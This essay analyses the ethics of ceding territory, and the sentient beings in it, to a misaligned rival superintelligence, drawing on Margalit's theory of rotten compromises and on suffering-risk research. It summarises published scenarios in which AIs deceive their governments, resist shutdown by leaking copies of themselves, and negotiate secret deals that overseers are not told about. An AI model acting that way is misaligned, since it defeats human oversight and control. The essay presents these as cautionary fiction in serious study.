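# Protecting sentient beings inside territory ceded to a rival superintelligence

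## What would be ceded, and who would be inside?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Much of the writing about superintelligence imagines a single system that either serves human interests or does not. Some writers imagine two or more at once, built by different countries or companies, with different goals and no easy way to defeat each other. These systems might fight, or they might make peace as states sometimes do, by dividing territory and leaving each other alone within it.

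The ceding side is the superintelligence that shares human values, together with the people it acts for. The rival is a superintelligence whose goals differ from human values and which is too strong to defeat without unacceptable losses. The settlement is their agreement to divide territory or resources. Ceded territory is the regions of Earth and space that the settlement leaves under the rival's control, including any computing hardware inside them.

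The moral difficulty is that the territory may also contain sentient beings, meaning beings that can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or pain. People are sentient, many animals probably are, and digital minds, which run on computers, may be. If such beings live in ceded territory, or come into existence there later, the ceding side gets peace only by leaving them under the control of a rival that has no reason of its own to care how they fare. It can refuse and risk a war after which the rival might hold everything, or it can sign, perhaps after asking for a protective clause, which would limit what the rival may do to sentient beings in its territory. Very little writing addresses this exact choice. Many of the relevant arguments concern states, and applying them to superintelligences is an extension.

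### Why divide territory instead of fighting?

War destroys resources both sides could have used, so there is usually some division that each would prefer to fighting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that two agents' goals are rarely identical or completely opposed, which leaves room for mutual gain as well as a risk of conflict.

Suppose the resources in dispute are worth 1, the ceding side would win a war with probability *p*, and war would inflict losses of *c* on the ceding side and *k* on the rival. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to the ceding side and 1 − *p* − *k* to the rival, so both do better with any settlement that gives the ceding side a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *k*. If the ceding side has an 80 percent chance of victory and each side would lose 0.1, that range is 70 to 90 percent. Political scientists developed this reasoning for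 states. They add that states often fail to reach such a bargain because neither trusts the other to keep it or because each hides its real strength.

*Agenda*, a research plan for trading with partially misaligned AIs (those whose goals are not quite what their developers intended), applies similar reasoning to machines. An AI that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world offers not to try, in return for its own survival and 20 percent of the resources. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its real chance to 5 percent, its share falls too. An AI that is 99.9 percent sure of winning offers humanity the remaining 0.1 percent of the reachable universe, and *Agenda* considers even that well worth taking.

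There is also a case for bargaining early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that human powers could make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) transforms the world, and compares them to insurance. Two powers that do not yet know which of them will dominate can both gain by agreeing to share, but, as with insurance, they have to agree before the outcome is known. Forethought's basic case for such deals is that every party improves its prospects by its own standards "and nobody else is hurt." A deal with a rival of the kind described above might not meet that last condition.

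Suppose it fails, and suffering makes each unit of territory the rival holds as bad, by the ceding side's values, as *d* units of its own territory are good. A settlement that gives the ceding side a share *s* is now worth *s* − *d*(1 − *s*). War is worth *p* − *d*(1 − *p*) − *c*, because defeat leaves everything to the rival. The smallest acceptable share rises from *p* − *c* to *p* − *c*/(1 + *d*). In the example above, it rises from 70 percent to 75 percent when *d* is 1 and to 78 percent when *d* is 4, but it stays below 80 percent however large *d* is. So the prospect of suffering gives the ceding side reason to bargain harder, but does not by itself make war the better choice. This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that a war has a winner. A war that ruined both sides would leave nobody under the rival's control, and if *d* is large enough, that could be better than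 peace. The second is that only the amount of suffering matters, and not whether the ceding side agreed to it, which many moral views would deny.

Whoever settles a galaxy first would probably keep it, according to an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge about war between civilisations that each control a whole galaxy. Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours has set out the argument. Lasers arrive without warning but cannot follow a moving target, and light takes about 2.5 million years to get here from the Andromeda galaxy. Projectiles at 90 percent of the speed of light can steer, but a defender who sees the launch has up to 250,000 years to prepare and only has to nudge each one off course. Invasion ships must slow down on arrival, so they have to carry their braking fuel the whole way. Millidge dwells on this weakness in the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's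 *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by converting and guarding its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours.

This holds for mature civilisations spread over many moving habitats but, as Wiblin stresses, not for a species on one planet, so it offers little safety in the years when the parties would be negotiating. But if the claim is right, a border would last once both sides had settled behind it, and the ceding side could not count on going back for anyone it had left behind.

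Rivals could also keep the peace by merging instead of dividing territory. A reply to the Forethought piece, in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, argues for one joint superintelligence in which the United States and China each have some influence, on the grounds that a single agent can trade between several sets of values more easily than two agents in separate camps, who may slide into threats or war. That seems right for two human powers. But if the rival is indifferent to human values, a merger would give its goals some influence everywhere instead of full control of one region, and it is not obvious which is worse for the beings affected.

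### Two published settlements

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios as a form of forecasting, has described two such settlements from start to finish.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, as both automate AI research. In late 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, they return to a weaker design whose reasoning they can read, and build up from it to Safer-4, a superintelligence that does what its American overseers want. DeepCent is less careful, and its superintelligence, DeepCent-2, has falsely convinced the Chinese government that it is loyal.

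In July 2028 DeepCent-2, without its masters' knowledge, admits to Safer-4 that it wants to accumulate power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information, and to pursue research tasks forever while spreading to the stars. It considers the Chinese population an annoyance. Safer-4 answers that it will one day help its own side fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. Something like a game-theoretic calculation settles the exact shares, which Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and will let Safer-4 do almost anything there. In exchange for a few percent more of the resources, it will even let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet.

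The two AIs then design a third to enforce the bargain. The White House learns the whole story, but Beijing learns only of a peace treaty. Around 2030, protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup follows. In its plot summary, the AI Futures Project describes the rival's reward as "some resources in the depth of space."

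In this story, control of a population passes from the rival to the aligned AI, and nobody consults the population. The case at issue is a transfer in the opposite direction.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two premises. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and its misaligned system, Agent-4, resists shutdown. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with the Chinese system that becomes Deep-2. When the White House orders it shut down, Agent-4 leaks itself onto the internet so that any government with enough computing capacity can run it. More than a dozen do, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. The aligned AI in this version is Elara-3, which belongs to another American company, Elaris Labs.

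By late November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have some control over drones and missiles in many countries and have begun work on biological weapons, but they put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent. In December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and the United States responds with restraint. The two AIs give up on provoking a world war and make Elara-3 an offer. Elara-3 could do as it sees fit with Earth. Deep-2 would take 50 percent of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 would take 25 percent, and Elara-3 would keep 25 percent in the service of the United States and its allies. Deep-2's share is twice Agent-4's because it has more computing capacity and the trust of a much stronger government. Elara-3 tells the White House about the offer, and the White House accepts. The other two AIs tell their host governments only about an arms control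 treaty.

These shares are far from the odds of winning a war. Elara-3 would probably win, but it is averse to the death and destruction, and like the humans it represents, it would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. With *p* at 0.9 in the arithmetic above, accepting 25 percent makes sense only if the ceding side dreads war as much as losing 65 percent of space. If each unit of ceded space were also as bad as a kept unit is good, the figure would be 130 percent. A quarter of the universe may have room for nearly everything humans want, making the rest worth little to them, but that would not reduce the suffering in the other three quarters.

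Neither deal includes any term about minds that the rivals create later. *AI 2027* has appendices on the aftermath, but they cover who controls the aligned AI and whether the story is a recommendation (it is not), and an early note sets aside the question of whether AIs are sentient as irrelevant to the plot. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave to terraform planets for "their own alien pursuits". The scenario describes humanity's loss as three quarters of its potential and doesn't mention anyone who might live in the ceded regions. These omissions don't show that real negotiators would forget the matter, since a short scenario leaves out most of what a treaty would contain. The AI Futures Project also doesn't want things to go this way, and has since called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

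### Four groups

Neither scenario cedes territory where humans already live, because the rivals happen not to want Earth. That depends on their preferences and bargaining position. If the parties in the 2026 scenario had divided territory according to what each AI controlled that December, China and more than a dozen other countries could have ended up in the rival's territory. Humans can at least say what they want, and some could leave.

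Any sizeable piece of Earth would include the animals already living there. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many times the number of humans alive. That figure excludes wild animals. Nobody bargains for animals in either scenario. Moving them would be hard, since wild animals need their habitat as well as transport. The change of ruler might not always be for the worse, because a rival that does not eat has no use for factory farms and farmed animals might stop being bred.

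Digital minds that exist on the day of signing are a less familiar case. In *AI 2027*, half a million copies of Agent-4 are running when OpenBrain cuts off their shared memory. If such systems are sentient, which remains an open question, a warehouse of ceded hardware could hold more inhabitants than most cities. Many might be copies of the rival itself and content to stay. Those that wanted to leave could cross the border quickly as data, but sending a copy does not remove the original, so someone would have to verify that the rival had deleted what remained.

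Minds that the rival creates after signing could vastly outnumber all the others. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds (Nick Bostrom's figure) and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. One star at that density would hold about a million billion times the present human population of roughly 8 billion. If one in a trillion of those minds led a miserable life, there would be 10 trillion miserable lives around that star, more than a thousand for every person now alive. These estimates describe what physics might permit, and nobody knows whether a rival would use its energy this way. But even if the aligned AI keeps Earth, as it does in both scenarios, most minds could end up under the rival's control. The ceding side cannot evacuate or consult beings who do not exist yet.

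### How they could suffer under a rival that is not cruel

Most of the mechanisms Sotala and Gloor describe by which a superintelligence could cause suffering require only indifference. Cruelty would require an interest in someone else's pain, which few people expect a superintelligence to develop by accident.

A superintelligence that runs a large territory would probably build subagents, such as worker robots or programs without bodies, to do particular jobs. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and evolution's use of it suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A rival might therefore build workers that feel pain if they work better that way. Sotala and Gloor call such workers suffering subroutines. Humans have empathy because it helped their ancestors live together, but a superintelligence with no equals in its territory has no such need.

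Such workers could feel more negative emotion, relative to positive, than humans or animals do. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's suggestion that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing out of fear or getting rid of something out of disgust, while positive emotions prompt open-ended activity, such as play, that builds skills and friendships over time. A rival that supplied its workers with everything their tasks required would want the specific responses but might have no use for the open-ended activity. Its territory could fill up with beings who feel fear and distress and almost nothing else. This is a conjecture based on a hypothesis about human psychology, but it describes how a very bad outcome could come about without anyone wanting it.

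A rival might also create sentient beings in order to study them. Bostrom has discussed an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about psychology or society, and then destroys them. He calls this mind crime. A rival might simulate the evolution of life on Earth, for science or to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals over that whole history. DeepCent-2 is worrying in this respect because its goal is to do research forever. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs win outright. They keep brain scans of dead humans for "future study or revival," and they engineer creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" to sit in offices and approve of everything. Those creatures seem happy enough, but the AIs did not design them for their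 own sake, and AIs with slightly different drives could have produced something much worse.

Neglect may be the greater danger for humans and animals already in the territory. In the same ending, the AIs' factories spread over prairies and icecaps and pollute as they grow, until the remaining humans get in the way and the AIs kill them all. A rival bound by a treaty might kill no one and still take the sunlight, water and farmland that the territory's inhabitants live on.

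Extortion differs from the other cases because the rival wants the suffering to occur, though only as a means. If it comes into conflict with someone who cares about suffering, it can create suffering minds, or threaten to, and demand concessions in exchange for stopping. The ceding side does care about suffering, and from every sign that it would make concessions to protect beings across the border, the rival can learn how much it could gain from a threat.

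Sotala and Gloor also consider a case in which the creators of the first superintelligence instruct it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens inside. They judge that this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty, since some of those billions of owners would want it. A settlement with one rival involves fewer owners and probably no sadists, so cruelty would not be guaranteed for that reason, but everything in the ceded territory would depend on a single set of goals.

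### Would an indifferent rival create many minds at all?

The rival's workers might not suffer. The argument that they would assumes that suffering is useful, and evolution is weak evidence for that. Evolution makes small changes to what already exists, whereas an engineer can start again, and a thermostat regulates temperature apparently without suffering. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Ben West that people who cause suffering are usually "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they are a cheap way to produce meat, and if growing meat from cells became cheaper, people would close them for the sake of efficiency. An efficient rival might drop suffering for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor also mention the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds that run on "gradients of bliss," guided by differences between better and worse pleasures with no pain at all. If such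 minds are possible and work as well as minds that feel pain, the rival would not need pain, though it would have no particular reason to avoid it either.

How common suffering would be also depends on what it takes to suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, a rival that never considers suffering will create vast numbers of sufferers by chance. If suffering requires something specific, such as the kind of self-model Thomas Metzinger has proposed, it could be rare. Nobody knows which is true, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the disagreement about minds created after signing.

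*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more hopeful economic argument for humans. It argues that even a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence stronger than humanity may have selfish reasons to leave people above subsistence. The superintelligence can take from people again if they have something to spare, and it can take less from people who are able to move to a competing superintelligence. Both parts of the argument look weak in ceded territory. Humans there would need to produce something that the rival could not make more cheaply with robots, and they would need a way out. A settlement that kept the border open to people would help with the second condition, but the first would probably fail within a few years of the rival's arrival.

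The risk of suffering also depends on how alien the rival is. A mind with no interest in anything like a person has little reason to build one. Sotala and Gloor warn of "flawed realisation", in which a superintelligence has values that are mostly human but wrong in some important respect. It would want to fill its territory with minds and experiences, and a small error in its idea of a good life could produce far more suffering than complete indifference would. As a historical example, they cite Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. A ceding side that looked for the rival most like itself, hoping to find common ground, might therefore choose a more dangerous one.

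## May an agreement ever leave people under a cruel ruler?

States have often made peace on terms that left others under a cruel ruler, and a side that cedes territory might be doing the same. Philosophers have written much less about which peace agreements are too bad to sign than about which wars are just. The main exception is Avishai Margalit, who took up the question in two Stanford lectures, *Indecent Compromise* and *Decent Peace* (2005), and a book, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009). His cases concern states and human beings, so applying them to superintelligences extends his work.

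Margalit mostly favours compromise. He thinks a country may permanently give up land to which it has a just claim if a lasting peace requires it. He would judge even shabby deals, in which the strong exploit the weak, case by case. He rules out only rotten compromises, agreements that establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, and he rules these out even for the sake of peace.

### What makes a compromise rotten?

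Any bargain is a compromise in the weakest sense. In the Book of Genesis, Abraham buys a burial plot from Ephron. Suppose, as Margalit does, that the plot is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they settle on 400. The range of acceptable shares calculated earlier describes this kind of bargain.

In the compromises that interest Margalit, both sides make concessions, although each had believed it could win everything with enough sacrifice. They have reached a deadlock, neither coerces the other, and each recognises the other's point of view as legitimate. A deal can lack some of these features and still count, but it is a clearer example if it has more of them.

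Recognition alone can be valuable to a ruler. In the book's introduction (also in the German edition, *Über Kompromisse*, 2011), Margalit discusses the treaties of 1884–85 in which King Leopold II of Belgium gave France and the United States trading advantages. In return, they recognised his personal rule over the Congo, where, by Margalit's account, eight to ten million people, half the population, later died. Margalit calls these treaties rotten because of the recognition. A ceding side that signed a treaty with a rival would likewise be accepting that rival's right to rule whoever lived in the rival's territory.

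Coercion makes the rule harder to apply. Margalit defines a threat as coercive if it leaves the other party with only options that are noticeably worse than those it had before. When someone asked about nuclear-armed regimes after his 2009 talk on the book, he said that one should make no deal with an inhuman regime unless coerced, but that under coercion the answer "may be yes," and he admitted that he had no recipe for such cases. This is a large concession, because a superintelligence that could kill everyone is at least as threatening as a nuclear power. If the ceding side accepts deals with a cruel rival only under threat, the rival also has a reason to make threats.

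Margalit defines cruelty as a pattern of behaviour that wilfully causes pain and distress, and humiliation as treating humans as nonhumans. In a rotten compromise, both are permanent and systematic features of the regime. A rival that values nothing about human beings would almost certainly humiliate them in this sense. It is less clear whether it would be cruel. If its factories took people's farmland, the resulting hunger would be a side effect, but a rival that knew about the hunger and kept building would be at least close to causing it wilfully.

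If a rival kept ordinary people like the contented, corgi-like creatures in one ending of *AI 2027*, well fed and without pain, it would be humiliating them without cruelty. Margalit calls an agreement that contributes to this "indecent" and reserves "rotten" for cases that add cruelty. Gillot-Assayag (2026), in *Margalit & Limits to Political Compromise*, objects that humiliation is too subjective to rely on so heavily, since people disagree about what is humiliating. Some white Southerners, for example, felt humiliated by desegregation. But Margalit's definition suggests that humiliation depends on how a ruler treats people, in which case people kept like pets can be humiliated without feeling it.

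He singles out these two evils because he thinks they attack the basis of morality. For him, morality concerns how people should treat each other simply because they are human, so a regime that treats some humans as nonhuman denies its premise. A Dutch review, *Avishai Margalit, On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, reports that he compares this to basketball, where a foul breaks a rule but smashing the baskets makes the game impossible.

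This explains why such regimes are worse than ordinary unjust ones, but it does not show that nobody may ever sign an agreement with one. If a vandal is about to smash every basket in the city, letting him have one court might save the game. There may also be simpler grounds for a limit. *The limits of compromise* starts from the idea that if killing is wrong, accepting a proposal that involves killing is wrong for that reason alone. It is less clear what this implies when the other party would do the killing, and Margalit's historical cases raise the same difficulty.

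### Munich and the US Constitution

At Munich on 29 September 1938, Hitler, Chamberlain, Daladier and Mussolini agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia populated by ethnic Germans. Czechoslovak representatives came to Munich, but the four leaders did not let them present their case. The following March, the German army seized the rest of the country.

Margalit considers the Munich agreement rotten because it was made with Hitler, whose racism denied that human beings share a common humanity. Margalit calls this radical evil. He does not think the terms made the agreement rotten. If Walther Rathenau, a statesman of the democratic Weimar Republic, had made the same demand on behalf of three million Sudeten Germans who wanted self-determination, Margalit would have considered it a respectable moral argument, even though one might reject it because Czechoslovakia would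 still have lost its natural and built defences. He does not fault Chamberlain's motive either, since Chamberlain wanted peace, and he considers Chamberlain's trust in Hitler a blunder, not a sin. Thomason points out in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* that it follows from this view that the agreement did not become rotten because Hitler broke it.

It is hard to separate the signatory from the terms in this way. Giving Hitler the Sudetenland was wrong partly because of what his government would do to the Jews and opponents who lived there, and Rathenau would not have done those things. Gillot-Assayag explains that Munich was rotten because it strengthened the Nazi regime. On that reading, who signs matters mainly because it helps predict what the terms will mean in practice.

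If a rival superintelligence is merely indifferent to people, it seems better to judge the terms of an agreement than to reject every agreement because the rival is a rotten signatory. Hitler set out to destroy an idea of shared humanity that he could have accepted, whereas a machine whose only goal is research is not opposed to morality and may never have had a use for it. Margalit has said, though, that he uses "evil" for behaviour and not for character, and a machine that treated people as raw material would behave much like one that despised them. But if the rival did count as radically evil, every agreement with it would be rotten, even one that gave it only some lifeless asteroids, and it is hard to see whom that agreement would wrong.

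Margalit considers the signatories of the US Constitution exceptionally impressive people, so he judges the agreement only by its terms. The terms allowed the importation of slaves until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped slavery. He thinks it fair to hold the signatories responsible because abolition was already a realistic option. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison later called the bargain "a covenant with death and an agreement with hell."

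The Constitution did not establish slavery, which already existed. To decide whether it was rotten, Margalit asks what its framers could have believed in good faith about its effects. If the soundest judgement available was that the union would help maintain slavery, the agreement was rotten. If they had good reason to think it would speed up abolition, it also matters how long the slaves would have to wait, and Margalit's limit is one generation. He calls this the desert generation test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness so that their children could enter the Promised Land. People may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody may force them to.

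James Madison disliked the twenty-year clause but defended it by comparing it with the existing arrangement, under which slave imports could have continued forever. Margalit thinks this is the wrong comparison unless the deal is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation. In the lectures, Margalit said that the clause pushed his test to its limit and that the union probably did more to undermine slavery than to maintain it. By 2009, he was blunter and called slavery "a cockroach in the soup" rather than a fly in the ointment, meaning that it ruined the whole Constitution and not just part of it.

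A settlement with a rival would have more trouble passing the desert generation test than the Constitution did. The Constitution at least allowed a change in 1808, and the framers could expect to argue about slavery again. Borders between superintelligences might be permanent, for the reasons Millidge gives. The ceding side could ask for a deadline by which the rival had to let people leave, and a deadline of twenty years might barely pass the test. When someone suggested a promise to abolish slavery after fifty years, Margalit replied that people now living must have the prospect of a different life. If the test applied to digital minds, the deadline might have to be much shorter, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 25 years in about nine days.

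### Yalta, where people were part of the price

In February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta to settle the shape of postwar Europe. Their agreement led to the forced return of people whom the war had left outside the Soviet Union. John Gray, in a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, puts their number at over two million. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but most were Soviet soldiers captured by the Germans, and some had never been Soviet citizens. British and American forces handed them over, mostly in May and June 1945 but some as late as 1947. The Soviet authorities executed many of them.

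This is the closest parallel to ceding inhabited territory, because the Western Allies held these people and handed them over. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, argued that the handover was necessary to keep the alliance together and bring home British and American prisoners of war whom Soviet forces had liberated.

Margalit replies, in Nigel Biggar's account in *Compromise*, that the agreement mentioned repatriation but not forced repatriation. Everyone involved understood that the Soviet citizens would be sent back whether or not they agreed, and the British and Americans knew what awaited them. Margalit finds no evidence that insisting on consent would have broken the alliance or kept the Western prisoners from coming home. He does find evidence that Eden was keen to avoid permanent responsibility for people who refused to return. He concludes that the Allies sent people back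 because it was convenient, though they claimed it was necessary.

Biggar, a theologian, is not convinced. He argues that Stalin was primarily responsible for Soviet citizens, and that those who had fought for Germany had committed treason, for which Britain executed some of its own citizens. He adds that the Allies may have strongly suspected what would happen, but could not have known. A biographer of Eden complained in The Spectator (1978) that many reviewers of two books on the repatriation had failed to see it in its wider context. Nikolai Tolstoy, who wrote one of the books, had acknowledged that context, calling British and American attitudes to repatriation unavoidably secondary to the main issues of policy towards the Soviet Union.

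The group included captured soldiers, who were not traitors, and people who had never been Soviet citizens, who were not Stalin's responsibility. Both facts count against Biggar's view. According to Gray, about 25,000 British and American prisoners were at risk, so the Allies handed over roughly eighty people for each prisoner whose return the Soviets might have delayed. That ratio counts against Eden's view, because it makes the trade a bad one even if such trades are sometimes permissible. So one can condemn the repatriation without accepting Margalit's absolute prohibition.

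Biggar's point about knowledge is stronger. In *On compromise and rotten compromise*, Hoover (2010) criticises Margalit for relying on historical cases whose outcomes are already known, which hides how hard it is to tell at the time whether a compromise will produce an inhuman regime. A side ceding territory would be trying to predict how a new kind of mind would behave for thousands of years, with no record to go on.

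At Yalta, the Western Allies also accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Margalit calls this rotten too, although he concedes that they could do very little about it. Soviet troops had already occupied Poland. Handing over prisoners seems much worse than acknowledging a conquest that can't be reversed, and a settlement could involve either. If a rival already controls a country's power grid and drones, the ceding side may be acknowledging a conquest, but if the ceding side still protects the people there, it is handing them over.

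Kirshner (2018) objects that Margalit treats compromises between leaders as if their citizens had made them. The problem would be greater if an aligned superintelligence signed on behalf of billions of people, most of whom had not heard of the offer.

### Leaving one's own people behind

The lectures also include an invented case that is closer to the ceding side's choice than most of the historical ones. A state called Over-Dog has conquered two provinces of its weaker neighbour, Under-Dog. One province, Bread, is full of Under-Dog people, who live under harsh military rule. The other, Butter, is nearly empty desert, but it contains a sacred battlefield and perhaps natural gas. Margalit stipulates that the oppression in Bread would justify a war, but the loss of Butter would not.

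Suppose Over-Dog offers to return one of two provinces, Bread or Butter, if Under-Dog gives up its claim to the other forever. Taking Bread is painful but acceptable, and Margalit thinks the promise to give up Butter binds even later generations, because a promise made for the sake of peace has special force. Taking Butter would be a rotten compromise, because Under-Dog would get the province's gas by abandoning the people in Bread. Under-Dog would also lose its right to fight for them later, though others might still have grounds to intervene.

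Now suppose Over-Dog offers only Butter, and only if Under-Dog gives up Bread. Margalit thinks Under-Dog should refuse unless the agreement includes an end to the cruelty and humiliation in Bread. He rejects the alternative of signing anyway, selling the gas, building up an army and breaking the promise when Under-Dog can. If the agreement does guarantee an end to the cruelty and humiliation, Under-Dog may sign, even though Bread stays under foreign rule, and it must then keep its word.

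Margalit is in effect asking for a protective clause. His prohibition applies to leaving people under cruelty and humiliation, so a foreign ruler who is bound to treat them decently may be acceptable. A ceding side could therefore give up inhabited territory without making a rotten compromise if it had good reason to expect the clause to hold. If it expected the clause to fail, including it would not help much, just as the word "repatriation" did not help the people whom the Allies sent back.

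A party can also refuse a settlement without starting a war. Margalit distinguishes permanent peace from a truce, in which the parties stop fighting but give up no claims. People who consider a place holy may accept a truce over it but not a permanent peace, and Margalit wants morality to treat cruelty and humiliation as religion treats attacks on the holy. This suggests, though he does not put it this way, that a truce with a cruel rival might be permissible where a treaty would not be. A truce avoids endorsing the rival's rule, but it leaves people under that rule, and the rival could use the time to become impossible to dislodge.

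### If Stalin was an acceptable ally, why not others?

Margalit defends Churchill's decision to ally Britain with the Soviet Union in June 1941. Yet by Margalit's own figures, which Gray reports, Stalin had by then killed far more people than Hitler had. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–33 and 700,000 in the Great Purge of 1937–38. If we must never help maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, it is hard to see how an alliance that helped Stalin's regime survive could be justified.

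Margalit answers that regimes can be evil in different ways. Stalin's was cruel and humiliating, but it kept, however perversely, the vision of a classless society for all humanity. The Nazis divided humanity into fixed races and placed some outside morality. He concludes that Churchill was right to side with Stalin, even though Stalin had more victims than Hitler by 1941.

David McCabe, in Commonweal, asks whether it is so much worse to kill an innocent Jew because one thinks Jews don't matter than to kill an innocent bourgeois because he is in the way of the revolution. Gray objects that Lenin also placed whole classes outside morality, since Lenin spoke of cleaning Russia of "vermin" and ordered the public hanging of at least a hundred prosperous peasants. Gray agrees with Churchill that Nazism and communism were both radically evil and that communism was the lesser evil at the time.

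Gray's account seems better, and Margalit's own desert generation test supports it. If a government may not sacrifice living people for a better future, its hopes for that future should not count for much in its favour. Margalit's distinction would also have the odd result of favouring a rival superintelligence with a distorted version of human ideals over one with no interest in humanity, even though Sotala and Gloor warn that the first could cause far more suffering.

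McCabe also argues that the word "maintain" could make the rule forbid all agreements with inhuman regimes, because any treaty gives a regime some legitimacy, and legitimacy helps it survive. Since Margalit accepts the wartime alliance, McCabe suggests that Margalit may mean that such agreements are wrong unless they help to combat an even worse regime. If there is only one rival, there may be no worse regime to combat. But its rule over everyone would be worse than its rule over a few, and preventing that could be the whole purpose of the settlement.

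This again raises the most obvious objection, that refusing can do more harm than signing. Margalit has answered it in two ways. In the lectures, he conceded that "come what may" was "an overstatement" and said a party may accept a rotten compromise if and only if doing so prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. In the introduction to the book, he asks readers to take "come what may" literally, and says that a rotten compromise is never justified and at best excusable. An excusable act is still wrong, though we may not blame the person who did it. The answer in the lectures is easier to defend, and its exception requires us to compare outcomes.

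Biggar still thinks the prohibition is too broad. In the 1902 Peace of Vereeniging, which ended the Second Boer War, Britain agreed to let the defeated Boer republics decide, after regaining self-government, what rights to give black Africans. Margalit's rule would probably forbid this. Biggar defends the concession as a delay, meant to avoid more war and an occupation Britain could not afford. He says Britain hoped that immigration and British administration would gradually change the republics. In his view, a party may stop pursuing a good for a time if it has serious reasons, but may not simply abandon it.

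But black South Africans could not vote in a national election on equal terms until 1994. That delay illustrates why Margalit wants a deadline, though it doesn't prove that Britain could have done better in 1902. A similar hope about a superintelligence would be even riskier. Governments change because people die, move or lose elections. A rival superintelligence would have good reason to protect its goals from change, since a version of itself with different goals would be less likely to achieve its present ones.

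### How much would have to be at stake?

Margalit traces our mixed feelings about compromise to two pictures of politics, one from economics, where anything can be exchanged at some price, and one from religion, where some things are not for sale. Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, fits the economic picture, while an absolute prohibition fits the religious one. Moderate or threshold deontology falls between them. As Cook explains it, some acts are wrong even when they would do somewhat more good than harm, but become permissible when refraining would have bad enough consequences.

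The political philosopher Michael Walzer applied a version of this view to the British bombing of German cities in 1940–41. According to Biggar, Walzer held that the British were wrong to target civilians and yet could defend doing so if nothing else could prevent a Nazi victory. Biggar dislikes this paradox. He thinks an act that is right all things considered can warrant deep regret but not guilt, and that we should narrow any rule that forbids such an act.

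To compare the three views, suppose that signing would leave 1 million people in misery for the rest of their lives. Refusing would probably free them, but it has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills all 8 billion people on Earth, so the expected death toll is 800 million.

A consequentialist would sign the agreement unless a life of misery is worse than 800 deaths. If such a life is as bad as one death, any extinction risk above 1 in 8,000 justifies signing, and if it is as bad as ten deaths, the threshold rises to 1 in 800. These figures include only people now alive. Including the future generations that extinction would prevent would strengthen the case for signing.

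An absolutist would refuse to sign even if war were certain. In that case, the million people would die along with everyone else, so it is hard to say that the refusal was for their sake. The absolutist can reply that the killing would be the rival's act, while signing would be the ceding side's own. How much that difference matters depends on how responsible the ceding side is for what the rival does.

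The exception in Margalit's lectures gives a less obvious result, because it weighs cruelty and humiliation only against worse cruelty and humiliation. If the war would be quick and painless, 8 billion deaths might not count. That seems unacceptable, and he could avoid it by saying that clearing humanity away like scrub is the most complete way of treating humans as nonhumans. He would then have grounds to sign the agreement, if a 10 percent chance of such an outcome is enough.

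On the threshold view, the answer depends on the threshold and on how to treat risk. Few people who accept any threshold would set it above 800 million lives. But refusing has a 90 percent chance of doing no harm, so someone who thinks only a nearly certain catastrophe can excuse a certain wrong might still refuse.

The people left behind would probably see the choice differently from everyone else. Signing makes their misery certain, whereas refusing gives each of them a 90 percent chance of freedom and a 10 percent chance of death. Many would prefer to take the risk. For the other 7.999 billion people, signing removes a 10 percent chance of death and takes nothing from them. Margalit's objection in the case of the desert generation applies here, because some people suffer for the benefit of others without having agreed to it. A consequentialist counts their misery but gives no separate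 weight to their lack of consent.

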